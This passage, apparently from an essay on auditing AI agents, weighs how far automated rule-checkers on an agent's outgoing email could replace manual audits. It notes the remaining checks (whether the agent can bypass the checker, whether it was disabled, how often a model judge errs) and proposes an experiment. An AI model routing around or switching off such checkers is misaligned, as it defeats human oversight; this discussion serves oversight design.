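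For a rule like P-7, a reliable checker could replace most of the manual matching of emails to grants. An auditor would still have to find out whether the agent could send email without going through the checker, whether the checker used the right version of P-7, and whether anyone had switched the checker off. Accountants do something similar when they test a company's controls instead of examining every transaction. The auditor's remaining work depends more on how often the system changes than on how many emails the agent sends, so the checker could save a lot of work when the agent is busy.

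The saving would be much smaller for a rule such as "disclose nothing that identifies a client". The checker could prove that a language model had approved each email, but someone would still need to test how often the model was wrong. Complaints and newly adopted rules would also still require later investigation.

Neither side has measured how much audit work real-time proofs would save. Researchers could test this by planting the same violations in a firm's email system twice and giving the auditors the checker's certificates in only one of the two runs. They could then compare what the auditors found and how many hours they needed.
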